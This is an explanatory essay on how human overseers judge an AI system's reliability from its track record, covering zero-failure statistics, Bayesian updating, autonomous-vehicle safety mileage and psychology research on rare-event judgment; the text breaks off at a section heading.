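# How human overseers form beliefs about an AI's reliability from its track record

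## What a run of successes shows about rare failures

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the power to accept, check or stop what an AI system does. That person, the overseer, might be a safety driver in a test car, a programmer who approves an agent's commands or a doctor who signs off on a machine's prescriptions. Most overseers can't inspect a system's inner workings, so they judge it mostly by its track record, the successes and failures they have seen or heard about.

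A track record is good evidence about common failures and poor evidence about rare ones. Someone who watches a system get one task in twenty wrong will soon have a fair idea of that rate. If the system fails once in a thousand tasks, the same person may watch for weeks and see nothing go wrong. Often that does no harm, but it matters a great deal when the rare failure does much more harm than an ordinary success does good, as when a system deletes a database or causes a death on the road. To judge whether people read such records well, we first need to know how much the records can support, which is more a question of statistics than of psychology.

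### Belief, trust, reliance and monitoring

In everyday speech, people mix up four things that researchers measure separately. A reliability belief is an overseer's estimate of how often, and how badly, a system will fail. Trust is the attitude that the system will do what its user needs, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is the overseer's choice to let an output or action stand. Monitoring is the attention the overseer gives the system while it works, and complacency means monitoring it less closely than its real failure rate and stakes call for.

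How much an overseer relies on an AI depends on more than how reliable they believe it is. A programmer may believe that a coding agent botches one edit in ten and still accept every edit, because a botched edit takes a minute to fix. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a long-standing view that people hand over a decision when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in themselves. If that is right, two overseers with the same belief about a system can rely on it to different degrees because they differ in self-confidence. In the paper's experiment, 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers recorded what participants believed about the AI's accuracy and, separately, whether they accepted its output or acted on their own.

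Monitoring can fail for reasons that have little to do with belief. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), is mainly about driverless taxis, but it also describes two separate problems with partly automated cars. Monotony wears down the driver's attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. A bored driver can know how often the car makes mistakes and still be looking elsewhere when it makes one. So a study that finds accurate beliefs doesn't show that people watch carefully, and we can't tell how likely people think a mistake is from a study of what they accept.

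### Two systems and their expected losses

Suppose an organisation can use either of two systems. System A fails on 5% of tasks, and each failure costs 20 units (dollars, if one likes). System B fails on 0.1% of tasks, and each failure costs 10,000. The expected loss per task is the chance of failure multiplied by its cost:

- System A: 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit per task
- System B: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units per task

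B's expected loss is ten times A's, even though B succeeds 99.9% of the time and A only 95%. An organisation that could not survive a single loss of 10,000 would have a further reason to avoid B, because such a loss would harm it more than many small losses adding up to the same sum, and expected loss does not reflect that difference.

If an overseer watches each system for 300 tasks, A will fail about 15 times and lose about 300 units in total, and it will almost certainly not have a perfect record. B's chance of completing all 300 tasks without a failure is 0.999^300, or about 74%. If a hundred overseers each watched B, about 74 would see a perfect record, and the other 26 would each see a loss of 10,000 units or more. The average loss would be 3,000 units per overseer, but hardly any of them would see a loss close to that. Someone who picks B after a clean run may be underweighting the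 rare loss (choosing as if it were less likely than it is), but may also simply never have seen it happen.

Researchers usually report an AI agent's performance as a success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They define risk as the probability that an agent violates a constraint, multiplied by the average severity of its violations. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

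Their formula also calculates expected loss, but the result depends heavily on the severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues score violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. If A's failures were low-severity violations and B's were high-severity ones, A would get a risk of 0.0125 and B a risk of 0.001. B would look much safer because the scale weights the worst violation only four times as heavily as the mildest, while the costs of A's and B's failures differ by a factor of 500.

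### The upper bound after a clean record

Write *p* for the unknown chance that a system fails severely on any one task. The chance of a clean task is 1 − *p*, and if the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes. At some value of *p* a perfect record would be a one-in-twenty fluke, and setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives that value:

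*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at that level. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They recommend using it for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases, it gives 10%, while the full formula gives 9.5%.

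For 300 clean tasks, the full formula gives 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. An overseer with that record can rule out severe failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones such as System B's true rate of 0.1%. If B did fail at the 1% bound and each failure lost 10,000 units, its expected loss would be 100 units per task, a hundred times A's. Showing at 95% confidence that B's expected loss was no worse than A's would require lowering the bound to 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean tasks. A rule that loosens review after a set number of clean cases relies on the same arithmetic, even if only implicitly.

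A few hundred more clean tasks do little to help an overseer tell a dangerous system from a safe one. With a system that fails on 0.1% of tasks, 74% of overseers would see no failures in 300 tasks, compared with about 97% for a system that fails on 0.01%. A perfect record is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely from the safer system, even though it fails a tenth as often.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one overseer in twenty would see 300 runs without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. The bound is also an upper limit, and a poor best guess of the rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when someone combines several bounds. Suppose a job has five steps, and every step has gone well in the same 300 runs. Adding the five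 bounds of 1% gives 5%, but the whole job has also gone well 300 times, so its own bound is 1%. The paper also warns about comparisons that mix methods. Comparing A's observed rate of 5% with B's bound of 1% does this, because the first is an estimate and the second is an upper limit.

### What a rational observer would believe

To get from a record to a probability, one has to say what one believed beforehand. The standard model is the Beta-binomial. It treats every task as a draw with the same unknown failure chance *p*, and it describes the observer's starting belief, the prior, by two numbers, *a* and *b*. They work like imaginary experience: the observer starts out as if *a* failures and *b* successes had already happened. The prior estimate of the failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* real tasks with *r* failures, the observer adds the counts, so that

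Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*)

and the new estimate is (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Biswas and colleagues use this model as their benchmark for a rational observer, and found that their participants moved in the right direction at roughly half the speed. They also found that people carried beliefs from one task to the next. A participant who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI's accuracy began the next about 3 to 4 points more confident, so a good record in grammar checking leaked into expectations about travel planning.

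When failures are common, the real counts soon outweigh the imaginary ones. When there are no failures, *r* is zero and the top of the fraction is just *a*, a number the observer made up. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much this matters with a medical example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues then suppose that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk is below 0.75%. With that prior, the estimate after 167 patients is 0.022%, and the observer can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

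The table below shows the same calculation for 300 clean tasks. The last column applies if the overseer knows that a severe failure would cause a loss of 10,000 units, as it does for system B.

| Prior | Estimated failure rate before | Estimate after 300 clean tasks | Expected loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 33 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.17% | 17 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.077% | 7.7 |
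| Beta(0.1, 99.9) | 0.1% | 0.025% | 2.5 |

Statisticians commonly use the first two priors when they want to assume as little as possible, yet the resulting estimates differ by a factor of two. The last two priors start from the same correct estimate but differ in how much imaginary experience supports it, and they lead to final estimates that differ by a factor of three. Across all four priors, the final estimates vary by a factor of thirteen, even though all four observers saw the same record and reasoned without error.

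In every row, B's expected loss is still higher than A's, which is 1. An overseer who knows the stakes therefore need not be misled by a clean record of this length. But the overseer has to learn the stakes from another source, because a record without failures contains no information about how bad a failure would be. Knowing the stakes also protects less as the clean record grows. An overseer with the last prior would start to prefer B after a little more than 900 clean tasks, and about 41% of overseers who watched B for that long would see no failure. An overseer with the first prior would need nearly 10,000 clean tasks to prefer B.

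Using the upper bound on an error rate can lead an overseer to underestimate a risk. Winkler and colleagues give an example involving co-author Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental blood screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the rule-of-three bound is used as the test's false-positive rate, the probability that she had the disorder is 1.8%. With the estimate from a prior that Winkler and colleagues worked out with medical experts, it is 5.3%. The pessimistic assumption about the test made the child look healthier than the evidence warranted. By the same logic, an overseer who assumes the worst about a warning system's false-alarm rate will be too quick to dismiss its first alarm.

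### Driving as the test case

People have worked through this arithmetic most thoroughly for cars, because the human failure rate per mile is roughly known and very low. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, treats each mile as a task. If *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, then *n* failure-free miles establish that reliability with confidence *C* = 1 − *R*^*n*. This is the same formula as the one for the upper bound, used here to find the distance. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

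That is the easy case, in which the fleet has no failures. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive before we could estimate its failure rate to within 20%, and how far before we would have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20% better than human drivers, if it really was.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
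|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

If a fleet's death rate is only 5% lower than that of human drivers, the last figure rises to 215 billion miles. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety through driving alone and would need other evidence, such as simulation, focused testing and pilot studies.

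Their calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car, which some safety engineers consider unrealistic. A December 2025 post on a safety-engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to existing confidence. As in the earlier Bayesian argument, a developer with good prior evidence needs less driving, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on confidence before it.

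Ten years later, these figures can be compared with real distances. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires if there have been no deaths. But Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a man died. Although the Waymo was waiting at a red light, the company's crash comparisons ignore fault, so by that count its record includes a death. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

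The evidence is strong for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about three crashes where the human rate predicts about 58. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had no such crashes, so Waymo gives a 100% reduction for all three, but the strength of the evidence in each city depends on the distance driven. By the rule of three, the upper bound in Los Angeles, after 67.1 million miles, is 0.04 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin the bound is 0.14, just below the human rate of 0.17, and a stricter interval that splits the 5% between both ends would raise it to 0.18. In Atlanta, after 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the absence of crashes there doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars are worse than human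 drivers.

In its own analysis of roughly 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 68% fewer of these crashes than for human drivers. Waymo was the only company in the study for which IIHS could calculate a crash rate, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles.

Tesla's robotaxi service is much younger. In July 2026 the company's head of AI cited more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Three divided by 380,000 is about 7.9 per million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes by human drivers is 1.9 per million. The claim did not define "notable", but even if the word covered every reported crash,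 the record was compatible with a crash rate four times the human one. By the end of September the total was near two million miles, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (Su Yang 苏扬, 2026), which drew on Tesla's quarterly results. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported that in November American regulators had records of eight crashes involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. Four of those cars were driving with no human supervision, and most of the crashes were minor. Dividing the four crashes by the two million miles would not give a valid crash rate, because the mileage covers the whole robotaxi fleet and stops in September, while the crash records cover one model and run later.

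### Four assumptions behind the count

The bound and the Beta-binomial both assume that tasks are independent and carry the same risk. AI systems often break this assumption, because they can fail every time on one kind of task and never on another. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If an overseer's 300 tasks were ten near-copies of each of 30 tasks, the record would count as closer to 30 tasks than 300, and the bound would be nearer 10% than 1%.

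Developers also change their systems, and a track record is direct evidence only about the version that produced it. If an update arrived after task 200, only the last 100 tasks directly test the current system, and they give a bound of 3%. The earlier tasks can still inform the prior, to a degree that depends on how similar the versions are. Waymo pools all its software releases in its safety figures. It argues, correctly, that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and adds that vehicle safety researchers commonly pool data this way.

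A track record bounds the failure rate only under the conditions it covers. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets but not motorways, and its cities get no appreciable snow, so no number of clean miles in Phoenix can bound the failure rate in a blizzard. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts similarly caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

The last assumption is that somebody notices a failure when it happens and counts it as one. For cars, what counts depends partly on how a crash is defined. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, IIHS judged only 22% serious enough for a person to report. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. When an AI agent puts a wrong figure in a long report or deletes a file without anyone noticing, the task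 counts as a success until someone finds the error. The track record an overseer relies on therefore depends on monitoring, and an overseer who looks away more often will see fewer failures. If the overseer catches only half of the severe failures, 300 tasks with none observed give an upper bound of about 2% on the severe failure rate, instead of 1%.

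## Judging the average, the spread and the extremes of a series

The rational observer in the Beta-binomial model counts every task, but human overseers work from memory, often without being told in advance that they will need a failure rate. Psychologists have studied what people learn from watching a series of observations since the early 1960s. Most of the experiments used plain numbers rather than AI systems, and most measured beliefs by asking participants to estimate something about a series after watching it.

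### The intuitive statistician

In 1967, the psychologists Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed this work in *Man as an intuitive statistician*. The review covered 110 articles and more than 160 experiments, according to *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021). Participants judged the mean of a series, how much its values varied, how strongly two variables were correlated, or how far new evidence should shift a probability. Peterson and Beach thought the answers were accurate enough for psychologists to base their models of judgment on statistical theory.

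People did best with averages. *Calculate or wait* (Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, 2013) summarises research showing that people's estimates of the centre of a series tend to have no systematic bias, but that people are less sensitive to its variance and shape. A failure rate is an average in which each failure counts as one and each success as zero, so it ought to be among the easier things to judge. People were slower to change their minds. Ward Edwards, who founded this line of research, wrote in 1961 that they moved in the right direction but not always by the right amount. Biswas and colleagues later found much the same for beliefs about AI accuracy.

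People had more trouble judging variance. Their judgments largely followed the real variance but were consistently too low, according to the 1967 review as reported in *The intuitive conceptualization and perception of variance* (Konovalova and Pachur, 2021). People also seem to judge spread relative to the mean. *Difficulties in assessing variance, covariance, and correlation* quotes Peterson and Beach's illustration that the top of a forest looks smooth and a cluttered desk looks bumpy, although the treetops vary far more in height than the things on the desk. Similarly, a $500 loss might look like noise in a system that handles large sums but alarming in one that handles small sums.

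Part of the trouble may be that people mean different things by variance. When Konovalova and Pachur asked 202 people to define it, about a fifth described distance from the average, as a statistician would. Others described the gaps between pairs of values, the range from lowest to highest, or the number of different values. In later experiments, the range and the number of different values affected people's judgments alongside the true variance. In a run of 300 clean tasks, every loss is zero, so there is no spread under any of these definitions. After one loss of 10,000 units, the range jumps to 10,000, but the number of different values only rises from one to two.

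The favourable view of 1967 lasted until 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities with a few rules of thumb, which sometimes lead to severe errors. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments and traced part of the disagreement to a change of method. The earlier researchers usually let participants learn from a series of observations, while the later ones mostly gave them written scenarios. An overseer who watches a system at work is in much the same position as the earlier participants, and one who only reads an evaluation report is closer to the later ones.

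### Naive about the sample

Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson offered a way to reconcile the two views in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). They proposed that people describe the observations they have quite accurately, but treat them as if they were the whole population. Their errors would then come from not accounting for how those observations might differ from the population.

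Hansson, Juslin and Winman had already set out the steps in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (2003). Someone who has to guess the population of Burma thinks of Asia, recalls a few Asian countries whose populations they know, and bases the guess on those. Short-term memory holds about four items, give or take two, so the sample is tiny. Asked how likely Burma's population is to lie between 25 and 60 million, the person answers with the share of recalled countries in that range. A proportion from a small random sample is imprecise but right on average.

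Asking for a range instead of a probability gives a much worse answer. A person asked for a range with a 50% chance of containing the true figure gives the middle half of the values they recall. But a small sample is usually less spread out than the population, and often off-centre. With four values from a bell-shaped distribution, the narrower spread alone lowers the range's chance of containing the true figure from 50% to 39%, and being off-centre as well lowers it to 34%.

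Suppose someone recalls *n* values and is certain that the next one will fall between the lowest and the highest of them. If the next value comes from the same source and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. Two of those places lie outside the range, so the chance that the next value falls outside it is 2/(*n* + 1). With three recalled values, that is one half. Hansson and colleagues got about the same figure when they simulated the process with the populations of 188 countries.

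A rare severe failure is the hardest case for this kind of memory. System B, for example, loses 10,000 units on one task in a thousand. A random sample of four tasks contains no failure 99.6% of the time, so its average loss is zero. In the other 0.4% of samples, the average is 2,500 or more. Across all possible samples, these averages have a mean of 10 units, the true figure, so the estimate is unbiased, but no single sample gives an estimate close to 10. The textbook correction for small samples doesn't fix the estimate of spread either. It multiplies the observed variance by *n*/(*n* − 1), which is four-thirds here, and the observed variance is zero in every sample without a failure.

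Even a thicker tail can be missing from a small sample. An outcome that occurs on 5% of tasks is missing from 81% of samples of four, and one that occurs on 10% is missing from 66%. The person then tends to see a single hump around a typical value, which Lindskog and colleagues call an illusion of unimodality. In another paper from the same year, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that participants sometimes guessed values that they knew, when asked directly, were the least likely of all.

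Knowing that small samples are unreliable is of limited help. *Understanding the Effects of Sample Size on the Variability of the Mean* reports experiments in which people took sample size into account better when asked about the accuracy of an average than when asked about the tails.

Juslin's *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician*, a report on five years of follow-up research, adds that when people get no feedback on a case, they fill in the outcome they expected and remember that. An overseer who already thinks a system is reliable may therefore remember unchecked tasks as successes, and so recall a longer record of success than they have actually checked.

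### Drawing the whole distribution

If people remember more than their answers suggest, a different question might bring out more of what they know. Daniel Goldstein and David Rothschild tested this in 2014 with 619 adults online. Each participant saw 100 numbers between 1 and 10, one every 0.6 seconds, and then predicted a fresh draw of 100 from the same bag. One group made the prediction by stacking 100 virtual balls in ten columns. Other groups estimated the mean, a range that would hold most of the values, or the value at a given place if the balls were lined up from lowest to highest.

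The table compares the drawn and stated answers for seven positions in that ordering, from the first ball to the hundredth. The last row shows how much of the true distribution fell inside ranges that should have held about 80% of it.

| | Drawn | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Answers off by three or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error, on the scale of 1 to 10 | 0.94 | 2.09 |
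| Values inside the "80%" range | 82% | 48% |

The gap was widest for the highest of the hundred balls, where the error in stated answers was about four times the error in drawn answers. Even for the mean, which people are supposed to judge well, the error was 70% larger when they were asked directly than when the mean was read off their drawings. People pulled their answers towards the middle when they stated single numbers.

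So participants had noticed the extremes, but a direct question failed to draw out what they knew. Goldstein and Rothschild suggest that having to place a hundred balls makes people search their memory more widely. Another explanation, from the naive-sampling account, is that people fill each column by estimating a proportion, which a small sample gives without bias. *Lay Understanding of Illness Probability Distributions* also found that people could estimate the mean and general shape of how long illnesses last. But in Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, participants were shown all hundred balls and the top value was never more than 10, so it doesn't show how people would draw a tail they had not yet seen.

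Drawing a distribution may not make overseers less overconfident. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) expected it to reduce overconfidence, but found that it usually made people more confident and sometimes made no difference, apparently because it reinforced what they already thought. In ten preregistered studies, participants predicted outcomes such as the score of an upcoming American football game. Some then assigned probabilities to all the possible outcomes, while others gave a range or did neither. All of them then rated their confidence in their first guess, and in one study they could also bet on it.

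Hu and Simmons also suspect that earlier evidence in favour of the method was partly an artefact, because people who see a row of boxes may feel they ought to put something in each, even for outcomes they consider impossible. Overseers given a box marked "deletes the database" might well put a few per cent in it without acting any differently. The two sets of experiments are compatible, since Goldstein and Rothschild measured how accurately people reported a series they had just seen, and Hu and Simmons measured confidence about a single future event. Asking people to draw a distribution seems a good way to find out what they have noticed, but it seems unlikely to make them less confident in it.

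People sometimes overestimate the probability of extreme results. In Urminsky's *Misestimating Probability Distributions of Repeated Events*, people did this when asked about processes such as ten flips of a coin. Experts did too, though less so. Everyone knows before flipping a coin ten times that ten heads is possible, but an overseer of a new AI system may not know all the possible outcomes.

### Early and late evidence

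Under naive sampling, the order of events shouldn't affect people's judgments, because the model treats early and late observations as equally easy to recall. In Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, however, showing the same numbers in a different order shifted stated answers by an average of 1.2 points on the ten-point scale and drawn answers by 0.4.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is the standard account of such effects. It assumes that people keep a running belief and nudge it with each new piece of evidence:

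*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ is the strength of the belief after item *k*, from 0 to 1, *s*(*x*ₖ) is the value the person assigns to that item, *R* is the reference point for comparison, and *w*ₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When people assess a claim such as "this system is safe to leave alone", they score each item from −1 to +1 and compare it with zero. The weight is α × *S*ₖ₋₁ for bad news and β × (1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) for good news, where α and β are the person's sensitivities to each. The same bad news therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

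Let both sensitivities be 0.2 and the starting belief 0.5, and score a success as +1 and a failure as −1. Each success then closes a fifth of the gap to 1, and each failure removes a fifth of the belief. Two overseers see four successes and one failure, in different orders:

| After task | Failure comes last | Failure comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
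| 4 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Their records contain the same events, but their beliefs end at 0.64 and 0.75. A Beta-binomial observer would reach the same estimate in either order. The first overseer's belief also recovers quickly, and three more successes bring it to 0.81, above its level before the failure. If an overseer is almost certain of the claim when a failure occurs, the belief drops to about 0.8, but after 20 further successes it is only about 0.2 percentage points lower than it would have been without the failure. With System B, an overseer's belief would have recovered from one failure long before the next was due.

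The model predicts that late evidence counts for more when people update after every item, as in the table. But when people judge a short, simple series only once, at the end, early items should count for more, and in a long series fatigue also gives early items more weight. Evidence since then mostly supports recency. Biswas and colleagues cite work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave the last outcome extra weight, and Madan et al. (2017) note that recent outcomes generally influence choices from experience more than older ones do. An overseer who approves tasks one at a time updates after each one, so recency looks like the better guess there too.

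### Memory for the best and the worst

Other research seems to contradict the view that people see only the typical case. In *Remembering the best and worst of times*, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2013) proposed an extreme-outcome rule: people remember the largest gains and losses too well and give them too much weight when they choose. Their participants chose repeatedly between a fixed and a risky option, so the experiments measured choices as well as memory. In a related experiment, people chose the risky option more often when it could yield the best result of the session than when it could yield the worst, although the fixed and risky options had equal average value in both cases.

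The same group and its collaborators have reported the effect across 15 experiments with more than 1,300 participants. Guo, Simonsen and colleagues still found it in a preregistered experiment with 277 people when up to seven days passed between learning and choosing (*People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*). Mason, Madan and colleagues (2022) found that people were very poor at recalling exact outcomes and instead made up plausible ones that leaned towards the extremes they had seen (*Biased confabulation in risky choice*).

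Researchers still disagree about what makes an outcome extreme. In *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?*, Holwerda and Newell contrast the view that people give extra weight only to the very best and worst outcomes with the view that the weight grows with distance from the centre. A loss of 10,000 units among zeros would count as extreme on either view. Giving extreme outcomes extra weight may be sensible. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that someone with little time to think does well to recall the events that matter most, such as one car crash rather than thousands of safe drives home.

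Research on the peak-end rule supports this. Under this rule, people rate a past experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In an experiment by Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and Redelmeier (1993), participants held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute in one trial. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, which included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, but ended less painfully.

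If overseers judged track records this way, one severe failure would dominate their judgment however many successes surrounded it, and 3,000 clean tasks would count for little more than 30. It is doubtful that the rule extends this far, because it describes how people rate discomfort they felt themselves in a single episode, while a track record builds up over months and its losses may fall on someone else.

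### Before and after the first severe failure

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can only over-remember an outcome that has occurred. The strength of the memory bias therefore makes no difference for an overseer who has seen no failures. But suppose an overseer has seen 299 successes and one severe failure, and recalls four tasks to judge the system. If all the tasks are equally easy to recall, the failure is among the four only 1.3% of the time. If the failure is a hundred times as easy to recall as any one success, it comes up at least once about 68% of the time. An overseer who recalls it once in four will then estimate a failure rate of 25%, when the record shows 0.33%.

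By this reasoning, the same habits of memory would make most overseers of System B too relaxed after 300 tasks, because they would have no failure to remember, and would make some of the rest too alarmed. People seem to rely on the typical case until they meet an extreme one, but how long they stay alarmed afterwards is much less certain. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, extreme outcomes were common, since the risky option gave 5 or 45 points with equal probability and participants saw both results repeatedly. Participants also finished learning before the delay began, whereas an overseer continues to see successes after a failure. In the belief-adjustment model, twenty successes almost erase the failure's effect, but under the extreme-outcome rule the failure would probably keep coming to mind.

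## Choosing repeatedly when a large loss is rare

An overseer who has formed a belief about a system still has to decide whether to rely on it. Psychologists study this kind of choice with a task in which participants see two unmarked buttons on a screen and learn what each one pays only by pressing it. Typically, one button always pays the same amount, while the other usually pays a little more but occasionally pays much less. Researchers mainly record which button people choose, which is closer to measuring reliance than belief. Some also ask people how likely they think the bad outcome is.

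### Learning the odds by pressing buttons

Barron and Erev, in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (2003), had participants choose between two buttons hundreds of times and showed them the result of each choice. In one problem, one button took 3 points every time, while the other was a gamble that took 32 points on a tenth of presses and nothing on the rest. The gamble lost 3.2 points on average, so it was slightly worse, yet people chose it 60% of the time. When the same amounts were gains instead of losses, they chose the gamble only 28% of the time.

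People underweighted the rare outcome in these two problems and in two others where the large outcome was the common one. In the second pair, they chose a 90% chance of winning 10 over a sure 9 in 56% of trials, but chose a 90% chance of losing 10 over a sure loss of 9 in only 37%. This reverses the pattern in the first pair, so a general tendency to take risks to avoid losses and play safe with gains doesn't explain the results.

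Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, gives the number of participants as 48 and argues that a simple rule explains what most of them did. The rule is to choose whichever button pays better more often, regardless of how much better or worse it pays. An overseer who followed it would prefer System B to System A because B fails less often, however large B's losses are.

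People in these experiments differed in two ways from those in earlier research on gambling: they chose many times, and nobody told them the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, separated the two. They gave 100 students in Haifa three problems each, out of a set of six. Half the students read the amounts and odds and then chose, which is a decision from description. The other half made a decision from experience. They could try both buttons as often as they liked at no cost, and then made one choice that counted. Four of the problems set a sure amount against a gamble, with 25 people in each group:

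| Sure option | Gamble | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

The difference between the two groups' choices is called the description-experience gap, and it averaged 36 percentage points across the six problems. Repeated choosing can't have caused the gap, since people in both groups chose only once per problem.

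Hertwig and colleagues compare the two groups to parents and doctors. A parent deciding about a vaccine may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while the doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen this happen. A programmer who has used a coding agent every day for a year and a colleague who has only read its incident reports could disagree about the agent for the same reason.

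### One loss in twenty

People are often very cautious about a rare loss when they only read about it. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Only 20% chose the gamble, as Erev recounts in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*. The gamble's possible loss is as rare as System B's and half as large.

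Erev contrasts this with an experiment in which people faced a similar choice 25 times. They could lose 1 for certain, or take a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. Both options cost 1 on average. The participants knew the odds, and from the sixth trial on they also saw what each option had paid. Before any feedback, 51% chose the sure loss. After five trials with feedback, they chose the gamble 65% of the time.

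Suppose people judge the gamble by the average of a few draws and compare that average with the sure loss of 1. The chance that *k* draws contain no loss is 0.95^*k*. One loss makes the average loss 4 in five draws and 2 in ten, so at either size the gamble looks better only if the sample contains no loss. In 20 draws, one loss makes the average exactly 1.

| Draws | No loss, so the gamble looks better | The options look equal | The gamble looks worse |
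|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 38% | 26% |

Even with 20 draws, more people would see a gamble that looks too good than one that looks too bad. Most samples of 13 or fewer draws contain no loss. For System B, the same is true of samples of up to 692 tasks.

### Why the rare loss counts for too little

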